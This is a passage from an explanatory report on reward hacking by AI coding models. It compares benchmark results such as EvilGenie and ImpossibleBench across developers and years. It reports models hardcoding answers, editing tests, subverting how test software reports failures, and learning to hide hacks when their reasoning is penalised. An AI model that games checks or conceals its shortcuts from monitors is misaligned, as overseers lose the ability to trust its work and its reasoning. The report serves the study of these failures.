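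Penalties can also teach a model to conceal its hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which Google applied pressure to a model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent, while the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

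The table below compares the predictions with the main results.

| Change | Prediction for neglect | Prediction for manipulation | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder honest work | More only if tasks compete for effort | More | Exploits rose for all 13 models |
| Faulty or impossible tests | No change | Much more | Hardcoding rose from at most 2% to between 22% and 44% |
| Stronger models | Smaller shortfall if inability caused it | More or less | Smaller gaps in SpecBench, but generally more cheating on impossible tasks |
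| Hardening | No change unless it checks neglected work | Less | Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% |
| Instruction not to cheat | Little change | Less | Hacking fell from 23.6% to 9.7% with a written policy |

### Rates in newer models

Many of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. The models in the Reward Hacking Benchmark and ImpossibleBench date from 2024 and 2025. Developers' own reports can show progress within one company, but different companies rarely use the same tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld cite Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On coding tasks that Anthropic chose because they invite reward hacking, its classifier flagged 14 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic has not released the tasks, so outsiders can't run other companies' models on them.

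EvilGenie's faulty problems allow a rough comparison across companies. The 2025 figures below show hardcoding by the three coding agents, and the 2026 figures come from Gomez's runs without a policy or reporting tool.

| Developer | 2025 model | 2026 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 44.4% | GPT-5.3-Codex: 22.2%; GPT-5.6 Luna: 15.6%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 13.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 33.3% | Claude Fable 5: 11.1%; Claude Opus 4.8: 6.7%; Claude Sonnet 5: 2.2% |
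| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 22.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 55.6%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 24.4% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models hacked less than their predecessors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison is rough because the 2025 figures come from only nine runs each and the agents used different tools and time limits. At least 25 of the two newer Gemini models' 36 hacks were test edits, and most such edits came with a correct solution. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus did not hack in 45 runs each.

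The 2026 version of *EvilGenie* adds newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It shows no significant trend in reward hacking over time across all developers, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld warn that this decline may be misleading, because improving models can solve more of a fixed set of problems without hacking, and reward hacking may have moved to harder tasks. Thaman's finding that the Claude 4.5 models used exploits only on the harder variants supports this warning.

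A model may also have a low rate of hacking because it hasn't found the shortcut. Hu and colleagues showed clean models ten passing solutions by a model that had learned to hack, then gave them other tasks. When the hack altered how the testing software reported failures, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 84.9 percent of its solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5 percent. The newer Claude Opus 5 used it in 17.4 percent, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. When the hack instead ended the test run early, which looks less like ordinary code, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 18.6 percent. An example makes a shortcut easier to find, and so lowers k, but the models differed greatly in how often they used it.
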